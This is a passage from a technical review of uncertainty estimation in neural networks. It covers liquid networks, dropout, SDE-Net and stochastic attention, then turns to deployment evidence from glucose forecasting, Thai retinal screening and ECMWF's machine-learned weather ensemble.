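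Thu and colleagues do make a claim about trust in a third experiment, which predicts sepsis in intensive-care patients. An LSTM with 128 units raised 151 false alarms, while a liquid network with 256 units raised two. Of the liquid network's alarms, 94% were correct, and they conclude that its alarms are highly trustworthy. But it detected only 10% of the sepsis cases, while the LSTM detected 22%. Raising a classifier's alarm threshold usually reduces both false alarms and detections, so an LSTM with a higher threshold might have produced similar results. A fair comparison would require thresholds at which both networks detect the same share of cases.

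### A bounded state with an overconfident output

Hasani and colleagues prove that the state of a liquid unit stays within fixed bounds, even if the input grows without limit. With one incoming connection and a positive $A$, the bounds are 0 and $A$. At $x=0$ the state's rate of change is $fA$, which is not negative, and at $x=A$ it is $-A/\tau$, which is negative. A state that starts between the bounds therefore cannot cross either of them. With several connections, the bounds are the smallest and largest of zero and the constants $A$.

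The proof assumes a sigmoidal gate. *MTLiquid* attributes the stability to a bounded gate and a positive base time constant, but these conditions are enough only if the gate is never negative. Hasani and colleagues also give the hyperbolic tangent as an example of $f$, which can fall to −1. With $\tau=2$, $A=1$ and $f=-1$, the equation becomes $dx/dt = 0.5x-1$, and a state that starts at zero falls without limit.

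With a sigmoid gate the limits hold, but a bounded state can still produce high confidence. Let $\tau=1$ and $A=1$, and let the gate be the sigmoid of a drive, which is the weighted input to the unit. For a large drive, $f$ is 1 and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2x+1$$

so the state settles at 0.5, inside the limits of 0 and 1. The table adds a two-class readout with a weight of 8 and no constant.

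| Drive | Gate $f$ | Settled state | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 3.96 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 98% |

A clear signal may produce a drive of 4 and a broken sensor a drive of 1,000, but the network's confidence is 98% in both cases. If both classes are equally likely when the sensor is broken, the network is overconfident by 48 points. Ordinary ReLU networks approach 100% confidence far from the training data, while this one levels off at 98%, but the difference matters little in practice.

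The readout weights determine where confidence levels off, and the theorem does not restrict them. Training with the log-likelihood can keep increasing them as long as this lowers the training loss. Many small weights have the same effect as a single large weight. For example, 100 units at 0.5 with readout weights of 0.08 give a logit of 4.

The duration of the noise matters because the state needs time to settle. If the state starts at zero, a burst that saturates the gate for 0.1 time units raises the state to 0.09 and the confidence to 67%. A burst of one time unit raises the state to 0.43 and the confidence to 97%. The unit therefore resists brief noise but not noise that lasts longer than its time constant, which is only 0.5 while the gate is saturated.

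Rapid noise can also raise confidence even if it averages to zero. Suppose a clean input gives a drive of −4 and a confidence of 54%. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 is then added to the drive, fluctuating much faster than the unit can respond. The unit averages the gate rather than the drive, and because the sigmoid is nearly flat below −4 and rises steeply above it, the average gate increases from 0.02 to 0.18. The state then settles at about 0.15, and the confidence rises to 77%.

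These examples show only that overconfidence is possible. If a second unit has a readout weight of −8 and the noise saturates both units, the logit is zero and the confidence is 50%. Whether noise favours one class depends on the trained weights.

### Dropout in a liquid network

Akpinar and colleagues argue that liquid networks have no internal measure of uncertainty and may be overconfident on noisy data. They apply Monte Carlo dropout to the recurrent weights, which connect each unit to the previous states. They use a dropout rate of 0.1, run the network 20 times for each prediction and use the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

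Although they call the network liquid, the update they give is

$$s(t+1) = \sigma\bigl(W_r\,s(t)+W_{\text{in}}\,x(t)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ can be a function such as the sigmoid or the ReLU. This is a discrete step of a conventional recurrent network, with no time constant and no elapsed time. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao note that such a step is equivalent to a simple approximation of a continuous-time network whose time constant and step size are both 1. A fixed time constant of 1 is not a liquid one, however, so the results say little about networks that follow the equation of Hasani and colleagues.

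Akpinar and colleagues tested forecasts of an artificial wave with added noise. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean. They expressed the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The signal's peak power is 100 times the noise power at 20 dB and about three times at 5 dB.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | $R^2$ with dropout | $R^2$ without dropout | Difference |
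|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.940 | 0.877 | 0.064 |
| 10 dB | 0.817 | 0.759 | 0.058 |
| 5 dB | 0.601 | 0.589 | 0.012 |

The version with dropout was more accurate at every noise level, but its advantage nearly disappeared in the heaviest noise. In the results Akpinar and colleagues report, the dropout version lost 0.34 from 20 dB to 5 dB and the plain network lost 0.29, although they write that the plain network's performance dropped more as noise increased.

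Some of the advantage may come from easier training, since a plain network that has not finished learning is a weak baseline for testing robustness. On a similar wave, with sigmoid units and 100 epochs of training, the plain network had an $R^2$ of 0.15, against 0.88 with dropout. With ReLU units and 1,000 epochs, the values were 0.90 and 0.91.

The classification results are also mixed. An LSTM was more accurate than the dropout network on breast cancer (96.4% against 93.7%) and arrhythmia (84.9% against 80.2%), yet Akpinar and colleagues list both datasets among those where they found their method superior in statistical tests. Other differences are small. The iris test set has only 30 examples, so the dropout network's 93.3% and the plain network's 90.0% differ by one example. The researchers also added noise to the classification data, but they report those results only for their own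 method.

The paper reports accuracy and error but no calibration error, likelihood or coverage, and it doesn't compare the variance across the 20 runs with the size of the actual errors. The uncertainty estimates are therefore untested, as is the claim that low variance means a reliable prediction. If both $R^2$ values refer to a target with the same variance, the typical error at 5 dB is about 2.6 times that at 20 dB, so the predicted spread would have to widen by the same factor to stay calibrated.

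There are reasons to expect that the spread across dropout runs would not match the forecast errors. The network trains on squared error and outputs a point forecast, so the variance across runs leaves out the noise in the data. The researchers also chose the dropout rate by its effect on $R^2$, not by how well the spread matched the errors. They describe how to update the input and output weights but not the recurrent ones. If the recurrent weights keep their random starting values, the spread depends largely on those values and on the dropout rate.

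Saturation causes a further problem in the sigmoid version. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 from four other units. With no external input, dropout at a rate of 0.1 gives the unit's output a standard deviation of about 0.08. If noise adds 10 to the total input, the sigmoid is almost flat and the standard deviation falls to about 0.00002. All 20 runs then agree, so the estimated uncertainty is almost zero even though the input is extreme. Dropout in the gate of a true liquid unit would have the same weakness, but dropout on the readout weights would not.

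### Adding randomness to the equation

A stochastic differential equation adds random pushes to the state as it evolves:

$$dx = m(x)\,dt + s\,dW$$

The drift $m$ is the state's rate of change without noise; $W$ is Brownian motion, a model of a particle pushed at random; and $s$ sets the size of the pushes. Repeated runs from the same input end in different states, and the spread of those states serves as a measure of uncertainty.

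It is also possible to calculate the spread without repeated runs. An Uncertainty Propagation Network solves coupled equations for the mean and covariance of the state. For a single unit with mean $\mu$ and variance $P$, a standard approximation is

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = m(\mu), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = 2\,m'(\mu)\,P+s^2$$

where $m'$ is the slope of the drift. The slope is negative in a stable unit, so the first term of the variance equation shrinks existing differences while $s^2$ adds new ones.

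Applying this to a liquid unit with a constant $s$ has an unwelcome result. If the gate does not depend on the unit's own state, the slope is $-(1/\tau+f)$ and the variance settles at

$$P_\infty = \frac{s^2}{2\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

With $\tau=1$, the variance is $s^2/2$ when the gate is closed and $s^2/4$ when it is fully open. A strong input therefore halves the variance, because a faster unit recovers sooner from each random perturbation. If $s$ is constant, the variance is lowest when the input is extreme, so $s$ has to grow when the input is unfamiliar.

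Another approach makes the end time random and averages the predictions from different stopping points of the same equation. This adds uncertainty only while the state is still changing. In the saturated example, stopping after one time unit gives 97% confidence and stopping after three gives 98%, so the average is just as overconfident.

### Training a network to add noise

Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *SDE-Net*, let a second network choose the size of the random pushes. In their model, time stands for depth. They treat the corrections that a residual network adds at each layer as small steps of a differential equation. The drift network learns to make accurate predictions, and the noise network sets $s$ from the features with which the equation starts. Training alternates between three goals:

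1. Adjust the drift network to predict the labels of the training examples.
2. Lower the output of the noise network on training examples.
3. Raise its output on substitute out-of-distribution examples, which are training inputs with heavy Gaussian noise added.

At test time, Kong and colleagues run the model ten times on each input. They use the average entropy of the predictions to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the final state to measure epistemic uncertainty. If the final state were a two-class logit with mean 4, a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave the average confidence at 98%, while a standard deviation of 5 would lower it to 77%.

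The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In the regression task in the last row, the networks learned to predict a song's release year and then received data on Boston house prices.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Single network | Ensemble of five | SDE-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, house numbers | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.978 |
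| House numbers, CIFAR-100 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| Songs, house prices | none | 0.598 | 0.844 |

Training on noisy examples does not explain this alone, because a prior network, an evidential method trained on the same noisy inputs, reached only 0.941 in the first test, lower than an ordinary single network. But in a separate test on adversarial images of house numbers, SDE-Net quickly became overconfident under a strong attack, and only the ensemble withstood it.

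SDE-Net's advantage was smaller when detecting its own errors on familiar images. Its AUROC was 0.968 on digits, below the ensemble's 0.975, and 0.923 on house numbers, above the ensemble's 0.910. It was also slightly less accurate than a single network on house numbers, at 94.2% compared with 95.2%.

Kong and colleagues present the result as a separation of aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the size of the epistemic estimate is largely arbitrary. The objective allows the noise network's output to fall to zero on training examples, and its output on noisy examples would grow indefinitely without a limit, so the researchers chose a maximum. A noise network that fully optimizes its objective outputs zero on training examples and the maximum on noisy ones, regardless of the training set's size. As with an evidential head, the estimate can rank inputs well without measuring how much the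 data leave unknown.

The objective, like Hein and colleagues' training on noise images, sets no target for slightly noisy inputs that still have a right answer. The main experiments measure detection, not calibration error, so they do not show whether confidence falls at the same rate as accuracy when noise increases.

### A stochastic attention circuit

Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning*, apply the same idea to attention in time series. An attention layer gives each earlier input a raw score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax and outputs the weighted average of the inputs' representations. In the stochastic circuit, each raw score $a$ follows

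$$da = \kappa\,(\phi-a)\,dt + \psi\,dW$$

The score returns to a target $\phi$ at speed $\kappa$ while random pushes of size $\psi$ disturb it. A network computes all three from the input, with sparse wiring modelled on the nervous system of a roundworm. If they stay constant during an update and the score starts at zero, then after time $t$ it follows a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \phi\,(1-e^{-\kappa t}), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\psi^2}{2\kappa}\,(1-e^{-2\kappa t})$$

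This exact solution removes the need to simulate the equation in small steps. The variance has the same form as in the noisy liquid unit, so a faster return lowers it. But here $\psi$ depends on the input and can grow when the input is unfamiliar.

The random weights still sum to one, so if two earlier inputs have representations of 1 and 3, the layer's output lies between 1 and 3 however large $\psi$ is. If a shared sensor fault makes both 3, the output is exactly 3 in every run. The random weights can therefore represent uncertainty about which earlier inputs matter, but not about whether all of them are wrong. A separate output predicts the noise in the answer.

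Training uses the likelihood plus a regulariser that compares ordinary inputs with copies that have Gaussian noise added:

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\text{variance across runs on ordinary inputs}}{\text{variance across runs on noisy copies}}\right)$$

The regulariser is small when predictions vary much more between runs for the noisy copies than for the ordinary inputs. It depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so variances of 1 and 4 give the same value as 0.01 and 0.04. It trains the network to rank noisy inputs as more uncertain, but only the likelihood term, which uses only ordinary inputs, constrains the absolute size of the spread.

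Unlike Akpinar and colleagues, Razzaq and Zhao report likelihood and calibration error, on ten tasks with five training runs each. In their most relevant test, on wear in machine bearings, they trained networks on data from three bearings in the XJTU-SY dataset, then applied them to two other datasets without further training. The table gives a version of ECE for regression.

| Method | XJTU-SY | PRONOSTIA (new) | HUST (new) |
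|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic attention | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| SDE-Net | 0.013 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Evidential head | 0.862 | 0.148 | 0.344 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.348 | 0.435 | 0.449 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.583 | 0.545 | 0.592 |

The stochastic circuit was much better calibrated than dropout or an ensemble on all three datasets, and its calibration did not get worse on new machines. On HUST, SDE-Net had a lower calibration error than the circuit in Razzaq and Zhao's table, although they state that the circuit's was the lowest. Across the ten tasks, the evidential head had the lowest calibration error on six, SDE-Net on three and the stochastic circuit on one. The circuit was still far from calibrated, with errors ranging from 0.08 to 0.40.

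Razzaq and Zhao discount some of the evidential head's low calibration errors because the head did badly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for forecasts of quantities. SDE-Net also did badly on the CRPS, but its scores are hard to reconcile. For a bell-curve forecast, the CRPS cannot exceed the size of the error plus 0.23 standard deviations. On HUST, SDE-Net's CRPS of 0.95 therefore implies an average predicted standard deviation above 3, while its likelihood implies a typical one below 0.06. Unless a few forecasts were extremely wide, the two scores must have been computed from different predicted distributions. The circuit's scores on a simulated car-racing task conflict in the same way, so the ranking of methods in this comparison is uncertain.

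## What happens when these methods are put to use

Nearly all the results so far come from two kinds of test. In a benchmark, researchers add artificial noise to clean data, as in the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. They can control this noise exactly, but it may not resemble the noise of a real sensor. In a retrospective test, they apply a network to real data collected earlier, as in the comparisons between hospitals and scanners. The noise is real, but the predictions come too late to affect anyone.

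A system in operation provides a third level of evidence, because people act on its output and have to deal with the cases it cannot handle. The drone flights with liquid networks came close to operational use but did not test uncertainty estimates.

### Turning uncertainty into a decision

A hospital could use an uncertainty estimate in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) reviews 53 papers, mostly on recordings of the brain, heart, eyes or muscles. In some designs, a clinician sees the uncertainty next to each prediction, so it has to be easy to interpret. In others, high uncertainty triggers another test. For example, a patient might get a heart scan if the network is uncertain about their electrocardiogram.

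The third use is deferral, in which the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. A neurologist typically needs about two hours to label the sleep stages in one night's recording, and deferral could save a lot of that work by leaving only the unclear stretches to check. Deferral requires an uncertainty estimate that separates right predictions from wrong ones.

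The usual rule is to defer every case whose confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it defers the 200 least confident cases and these include 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain among the 800 accepted cases, an error rate of 5%. The table extends the example to other thresholds.

| Deferred | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among accepted cases |
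|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| 400 | 80 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 10 | 2.5% |

Plotting the last column against the share of cases accepted gives a risk–coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the system decides itself, not the share of true values inside an interval. If the network deferred cases at random, the error rate would stay at 10% however many it deferred. With a perfect ranking, the first 100 deferrals would remove every error. Like the AUROC, the curve depends on how the network ranks its cases, not on calibration.

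The 5% figure doesn't include the time people spend reviewing deferred cases. The network had classified 140 of the 200 deferred cases correctly, so a person reviews 3.3 cases for each error caught. At five minutes a case, the 200 reviews take almost 17 hours. Deferring 400 cases instead of 200 catches only 20 more errors, which is one for every ten additional reviews.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 10% of the deferred cases wrong, that adds 20 errors to the network's 40, and the overall error rate is 6%. If the reviewer gets 30% wrong, the total is back to 100 errors, the same as without deferral. This is plausible because cases that are hard for a network may also be hard for people, particularly if noise has destroyed the information both need.

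Calibration matters when costs determine the threshold. Let an error cost $C$, a review cost $R$, and let the reviewer be wrong with probability $e$. Accepting a prediction with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and deferring it costs $R + eC$. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p \;>\; \frac{R}{C} + e$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the system should defer every case with a confidence below 93%. If the network is overconfident by 15 points, a prediction at 93% is right only 78% of the time. Accepting it costs 4.4 times as much as a review on average, while deferring it costs 1.4 times as much.

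### When noise rises after the threshold is set

Suppose someone sets a 70% confidence threshold for the clean-trained network in the two-class example because it gives acceptable results on clean data, and then the sensor gets worse. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 readings. In the last row, the disturbance halves the signal and adds noise of variance 0.5.

| Readings | Deferred | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted cases |
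|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 205 | 77 | 9.7% |
| Noise variance 3 | 148 | 238 | 28% |
| Signal halved, noise variance 0.5 | 322 | 143 | 21% |

With noise of variance 3, the system defers fewer cases but makes three times as many errors. Someone who monitored only the number of deferrals might conclude that the inputs had become easier. When the signal is halved, the reviewers' workload grows by more than half, but the error rate still doubles.

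Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Under noise of variance 3, deferring the least confident 20% of readings would lower the error rate only from 28% to 27%, and the system would have to defer 90% to get back to 9.7%. Lehmann and colleagues likewise found that discarding the least confident predictions eventually stopped helping on a benchmark of satellite images with added cloud and noise.

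Checking the inputs can work better. In the example, noise of variance 3 raises the variance of the readings from 2 to 5, which is easy to detect without labels. The system could then stop and flag the sensor for replacement. But quality checks also have drawbacks, as the screening programme in Thailand showed.

### Glucose forecasts for people with diabetes

The most direct recent comparison on medical data is a retrospective study, *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026), which forecast the blood glucose of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin had recorded each person's glucose every five minutes for at least two weeks. The networks used these readings, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and one further measurement, such as heart rate, to predict glucose up to 30 or 60 minutes ahead.

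The researchers used two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit) and a transformer, which uses attention to weigh earlier readings. They gave each network either Monte Carlo dropout or an evidential regression head. The baseline was Bayesian ridge regression, a linear method that puts a probability distribution over its weights. The researchers used the first 60% of each patient's recording for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing.

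The table shows results for the 30-minute forecasts with heart rate as the additional input. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. The rank correlation compares the predicted uncertainty with the size of the error. A low is a glucose level below 70 mg/dl, and severe lows can lead to convulsions and coma.

| Method | Average relative error | Calibration error | Correlation with error | Lows detected |
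|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 4.4% | none | none | 78% |
| Transformer with dropout | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 87% |
| Transformer with evidential head | 4.1% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 5.7% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 94% |

The evidential transformer was the best calibrated model, and its advantage over dropout held for both forecast lengths and all four sets of inputs. The dropout intervals were too narrow, and the ridge regression intervals were too wide.

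Much of the gap between the evidential head and dropout probably comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They trained the dropout networks on squared error and took the intervals from the spread of repeated runs, which leaves out the noise in the data. The evidential head's total variance includes that noise. The study did not test a network with one output for the mean and one for the variance, which would have been a fairer baseline.

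The result is compatible with Meinert and colleagues' criticism of evidential regression, because that criticism was about how the method splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and Tan and McBeth tested only the total. They also point out that an earlier evidential glucose model built its intervals from the epistemic part alone, which is a mistake because forecast error includes both parts.

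Ridge regression is a useful baseline for judging how much the networks added. It usually assumes the same noise level for every input, so its uncertainty varies only with how unusual the recent readings are. This uncertainty tracked the errors about twice as well as dropout's did.

Tan and McBeth also compared uncertainty with clinical risk, using an error grid in which an international group of clinicians sorted forecasting errors into five zones from no risk to extreme risk. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.21 for the evidential transformer, nearly the same as the 0.20 for ridge regression. These values are low partly because risky errors were rare. About 97% of the forecasts fell in the no-risk zone, and with so many ties even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.3.

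The intervals could trigger earlier warnings. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast stayed above the threshold for a low when the real level had already crossed it, but the interval extended below the threshold. An alarm that responded to the interval would have caught this low. It would also have given more false alarms, so a patient or clinician would have to choose how many to tolerate.

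The study measured calibration and detection, but nobody received a warning or changed an insulin dose because of it. The test data came from later days of the same 25 people, so the results provide little evidence about how the methods would perform on a new patient. The sensor supplied both the inputs and the values treated as true. If it read too high for a week, the forecasts could match its readings perfectly and the test would not reveal the error.

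### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease has been used in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Without it, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. The network could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes.

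Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The developers had trained the network on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality. The researchers found that clinics with limited resources had difficulty taking photographs that met this threshold. Nurses often worked in poor light and scanned dozens of patients an hour. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

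Deferral in this study depended on the quality of the photograph, which is closer to the image-quality check that Ferdous recommends for vision-language models than to an ensemble or an evidential head. The study therefore provides evidence about the consequences of deferring cases, but not about which uncertainty estimate is best.

The rejections mostly affected patients and nurses. At first, anyone with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and considered the appointment unnecessary. Some lost time trying to retake or edit images until the system accepted them.

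In the threshold formula, the designers had treated a review as a small burden, but it also took a day of the patient's time. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team responded by having eye specialists look at rejected images together with the patient's medical records, instead of having the system refer the patient automatically. This made each deferral less of a burden without changing the network or its threshold.

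Accepted images also caused delays, because the system had to upload every photograph for processing. Several clinics had slow internet connections, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day. But Beede found that an immediate positive result could give nurses confidence and speed up referrals.

A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Of these, 31.5% received a referral. The reasons included eye disease, low visual acuity and ungradable images, so this figure alone does not show how much work poor photographs caused.

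The system detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, while regional specialists who looked at the same images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease. This is strong evidence that the system is accurate in real clinics. However, the specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not test what would happen if the system made the accepted decisions alone.

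The study also measured diagnoses rather than eyesight. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment on the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists several supposed advantages as open questions, including whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend their referrals. Marking an image as ungradable likewise protects the patient from a confident mistake only if someone eventually examines the eye.

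Photograph quality also varies between sites, which makes it hard to use a threshold set at one site in another. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in research at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A threshold that defers 5% of patients in an eye clinic could therefore defer about 15% in primary care, where screening programmes are most useful.

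Google has continued to use the system. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the system has screened more than 200,000 patients, but this figure doesn't measure whether they benefited.

### A weather ensemble in daily operation

Weather forecasting is a better setting for testing predicted uncertainty because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has run a machine-learned ensemble called AIFS ENS since July 2025. AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts at a time, each up to 15 days ahead, and runs alongside an older ensemble that simulates the physics of the atmosphere.

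Unlike a deep ensemble, AIFS ENS produces all its members from a single trained network. The network receives random noise in its middle layers, and a different draw of the noise gives a different forecast (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). Most members also start from slightly altered estimates of the current weather.

Earlier networks trained on squared error produced forecasts that were too smooth. That made the members of an ensemble too similar, so the forecast probabilities did not match reality. ECMWF instead trained AIFS ENS with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). During training, the network makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of each value $y$. For two forecasts, one standard form of the score is

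$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2} - \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

If the true temperature is 10 °C and the forecasts are 8 °C and 12 °C, the score is 2 − 2 = 0, the best possible. If the forecasts are 12 °C and 14 °C, the score is 3 − 1 = 2, the distance from the truth to the nearer forecast. The network draws the noise for each forecast independently, so it cannot ensure that the two land on opposite sides of the truth. Both will sometimes land far away on the same side if the spread is too wide, and they will often miss on the same side if it is too narrow. On average, the best spread is the one that matches the real uncertainty.

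Forecasters check the result by comparing spread with error. If the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the ensemble mean's error has a variance of $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the members and $M$ is the number of members. With 50 members, the typical error should be only 1% larger than the spread.

In operation, the ensemble was underconfident about a range of variables because its spread was too large. For example, ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the spread in temperature at a pressure of 850 hPa, about 1.5 km above sea level, exceeded the error between days 2 and 8 of the forecast. Lang and Magnusson say the likely reason is that the network starts from the same altered weather estimates as the physics-based ensemble, and the size of the alterations suits a system with larger errors. Before the launch, *AIFS-CRPS*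 (2024) had already found excessive spread outside the tropics in the version under development.

An underconfident forecast tends to cause unnecessary precautions. Suppose a similar fault affected forecasts of temperatures near the ground. If the forecast is 2 °C and its typical error is 1.5 °C, the chance of frost is 9%. With a predicted spread of 2 °C, the stated chance would be 16%. A fruit grower who protects the trees whenever the chance is at least 10% would then pay for protection that the true 9% risk did not justify.

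The machine-learned forecasts were nevertheless more accurate than those of the physics-based ensemble on most measures. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that they typically reduced medium-range errors by 5–15%. They located tropical cyclones more accurately but usually underestimated their strength. The comparison uses scores, including the CRPS, that reward accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score better even if its spread is too wide.

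A model can also score well on average and still fail in extreme weather. In April 2025, a storm brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs that an extreme event was possible but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson name its coarser grid, about 30 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based system, as one likely factor. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, AIFS ENS was closer to the observed temperatures.

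ECMWF also caused a distribution shift itself when it upgraded its physics-based model in 2026. Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present weather that combines observations with that model, so the upgrade, which included changes to the treatment of snow and sea ice, changed the inputs to the network. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in advance tests that the new inputs increased the old network's errors in temperature two metres above the ground by up to 20%. They do not report whether the predicted spread rose with the error, which a test of the uncertainty would require.

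Retraining repaired most of the damage. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used five months of data from early versions of the upgraded system. A final training step on this data alone either overfitted or failed to learn the new patterns, and mixing it with the existing operational data worked better. Arctic temperature forecasts remained weak. In the version that makes a single forecast, their errors were up to 30% larger than before when measured against the new analysis, though the increase was less evident against observations.

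ECMWF controlled the upgrade and had tested it beforehand, so it could introduce the retrained networks on the same day as the new inputs, 12 May 2026. A clinic gets no advance warning when its camera slowly degrades.

### What uncertainty costs to run

The weather ensemble is also evidence that making many forecasts need not take much time or energy. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 60 steps, so 51 members need 3,060 evaluations of the network. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* reports that a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. According to ECMWF (2025), the system is more than ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

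These savings apply to the forecast itself. The network still needs the physics-based system to estimate the current weather, and ECMWF still runs the physics-based ensemble for finer detail. The savings are also relative to an alternative that requires an exceptional amount of computation. Making 51 runs instead of one would be a large increase for a network that already runs quickly on a cheap device.

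In the clinics, computing was a minor part of the delay. A slow connection could hold up every patient, and a rejected photograph could add a trip to another town. In glucose forecasting, a new reading arrives only every five minutes, which should leave ample time for 20 dropout runs on a small network. In both settings, the time people spend on deferred cases and false alarms is likely to be a greater burden than the computing.

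### Whether anyone has shown fewer harmful errors

None of these studies shows that adding an uncertainty estimate led to fewer harmful errors. The glucose study did not affect anyone's treatment. The Thai studies measured accuracy, workflow and nurses' reactions, but did not compare patients screened with and without deferral. ECMWF measured the quality of its forecasts, but not the decisions people based on them.

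There is also little evidence here on how people respond to a stated probability. The Thai nurses reacted to a verdict of "ungradable", and they were frustrated partly because they disagreed with it. A nurse shown a confidence of 60% might behave differently, perhaps taking a better photograph or ignoring the number. In their review of biosignal research, de Jong and colleagues conclude that promising methods exist but that the field needs research on how people and systems interact with them in clinics.

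A risk–coverage curve from retrospective data cannot replace a trial of deferral in practice, because it treats every deferred case as solved. A patient may miss the follow-up appointment, or a tired reviewer may agree with the network's mistake. A convincing trial would randomly assign clinics or patients to the same network with or without deferral, then count the harmful errors in each group, including those made by reviewers or caused by waiting.

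Such a trial would have to be large because serious errors are rare. Suppose deferral lowers the rate of harmful errors from 1% to 0.6%, the same proportional reduction as the drop from 10% to 6% in the worked example. Researchers would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would be twice the size of the Thai cohort, and assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients would raise the number further.
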